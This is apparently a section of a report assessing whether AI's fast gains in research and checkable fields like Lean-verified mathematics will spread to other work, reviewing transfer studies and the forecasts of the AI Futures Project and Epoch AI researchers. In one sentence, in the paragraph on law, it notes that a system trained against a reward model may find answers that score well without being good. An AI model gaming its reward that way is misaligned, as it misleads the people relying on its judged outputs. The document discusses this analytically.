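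Suppose that learning a laboratory skill takes 10,000 trials of one week each, and that each trial depends on the one before, so the whole process takes about 192 years. A method that needed a hundredth as many trials would cut this to less than two years, while one that needed a hundredth as much computing power would save almost no time. Algorithmic efficiency measures only the use of computing power, so it could rise enormously without making the skill any quicker to learn. An AI whose goal was to raise algorithmic efficiency would have little reason to look for methods that need fewer trials, unless someone asked it to.

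Law has a different problem, because a program can check that a contract cites a real statute but not whether it would protect a client in a future dispute. Even a court's ruling is poor feedback, because good arguments sometimes lose. A reward model can replace the checker, as it did in Yin and colleagues' chat training. But someone has to collect the human judgements it learns from, and a system that trains against it for long enough may find answers that score well without being good.

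Skills in such fields also seem to have less in common than mathematics and programming do. Hu and colleagues found that training on knowledge-heavy subjects did not improve performance even on other subjects of that kind. One model's score on a test of checking statements against tables fell from 64 to 48 per cent after it was trained on finance. Developers may therefore have to solve the feedback problem separately for each profession.

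Limited resources might also produce a gap. Goldfeder and colleagues, who argue for specialists, point out that generalist organisms have traits suited to several environments but never the best combination for any one. A company short of chips might train its AI researchers only for research. At small scale, though, a model can gain breadth with little loss in its specialty. When Yin and colleagues replaced half the mathematics prompts with chat prompts, keeping the total at 5,000 and using the reward model for both, the mathematics score fell from 78.8 to 78.6 and the chat score rose from 34 to 54.

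Slow feedback is a stronger reason than limited resources to expect a gap between progress in AI research and progress in other work. More efficient learning and AI labour would probably improve AI's abilities across much of office work, where most of the material is on computers and an expert can judge a draft in minutes. They would help less with work in which an attempt takes weeks or a mistake injures someone. In those fields, each improvement in algorithms could well add less ability than the last, until robots, laboratories or ordinary use supplied more data.

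### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of fast progress with reliable feedback. Fable 5.2 produced its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem nearly nine times as fast as Claude produced the first one. Because Lean checks proofs automatically, developers can let a model attempt as many as their computing power allows without paying mathematicians to mark them.

These proofs are strong evidence that AI can do very long and difficult work when the goal is exact, but much weaker evidence that its abilities are broad. Mathematicians had already stated and proved Fermat's theorem, so Claude didn't have to choose the problem or decide what would count as solving it. Even AI's new result about fluid flow answered a question mathematicians had asked. GPT-6 Astra's strength in mathematics did not make it reliable at Epoch AI's own work.

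AI has also improved quickly at work that is harder to check. Fable's score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between versions 5.1 and 5.2, which is good evidence that progress on computer-based work hasn't plateaued so far. The gain could have come from better general methods or from training on similar projects, and only the first would count as spillover from AI research.

Chan and colleagues allow that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. Mathematical results would then be a misleading warning sign of AI's progress in other fields. A company's models could solve famous mathematical problems every month without improving any faster at nursing or plumbing.

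### Two forecasts that depend on breadth

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts that AI will first fully automate coding, then research taste, meaning the judgement to choose worthwhile experiments. An intelligence explosion would then lead to superintelligence, which the project defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. This version puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it forecasts a smaller speed-up in AI research before that point.

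Coding and research taste are both narrow capabilities in Cunningham and colleagues' sense, since both help to improve algorithms. Only the last step in the sequence, superintelligence, requires breadth. If transfer to other capabilities weakened sharply, the automated coder and the automated researcher could both arrive when forecast, and progress could still stall at a system that was superhuman at AI research and ordinary at much else. The forecast of superintelligence therefore depends on assumptions about both transfer and returns to research.

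In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute the popular view that AI will change the economy mainly by automating research. They argue that most of what researchers do is not pure reasoning. It also takes the ability to pursue goals independently, work with images and other media, and stay coherent over long projects. They think AI would therefore need broad abilities before it could do the whole job. By then it could do most other jobs too, and using it throughout the economy would be worth far more than using it for research alone.

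Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu explain this outlook in the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They expect AGI in 2045 or later and consider an intelligence explosion implausible, but expect AI eventually to make the economy double every year or two. Besiroglu told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would shorten Erdil's estimate for automating all remote work by about five years, or 20 per cent. Barnett agrees with them about the route but has predicted a transformed economy within 10 to 15 years, compared with Erdil's 30 or more. Erdil and Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, which gives them a commercial interest in broad automation.

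Their dates look late now that agents work for days on loosely specified problems. Their argument about research has held up better. The agents that wrote papers for Kirgis and colleagues handled the engineering but failed at the judgement, which fits the claim that a researcher's job needs more than checkable skills. But a company can speed up its research without automating the whole job. Anthropic estimated in August that Claude was leading a quarter of its research and development. In November, the best agent still failed more than half of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. These measures can't be compared exactly, but they suggest that AI can take over a good deal of AI research before it is reliable at ordinary work.

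The two outlooks differ on what would broaden AI's abilities. If the AI Futures Project's sequence is right, abilities in most fields should rise soon after AI automates research, with fairly little new data from outside. On Erdil and Barnett's account, each field should improve as companies use AI in it and collect data from that use. Developers could test this by using each year's methods to train a model on the same data with the same compute, then comparing the models in fields that have no automatic checker. Broad gains that kept pace with gains in coding would support the AI Futures Project's sequence. If the gains shrank with each new method and returned only when developers added data, that would support Erdil and Barnett's account.
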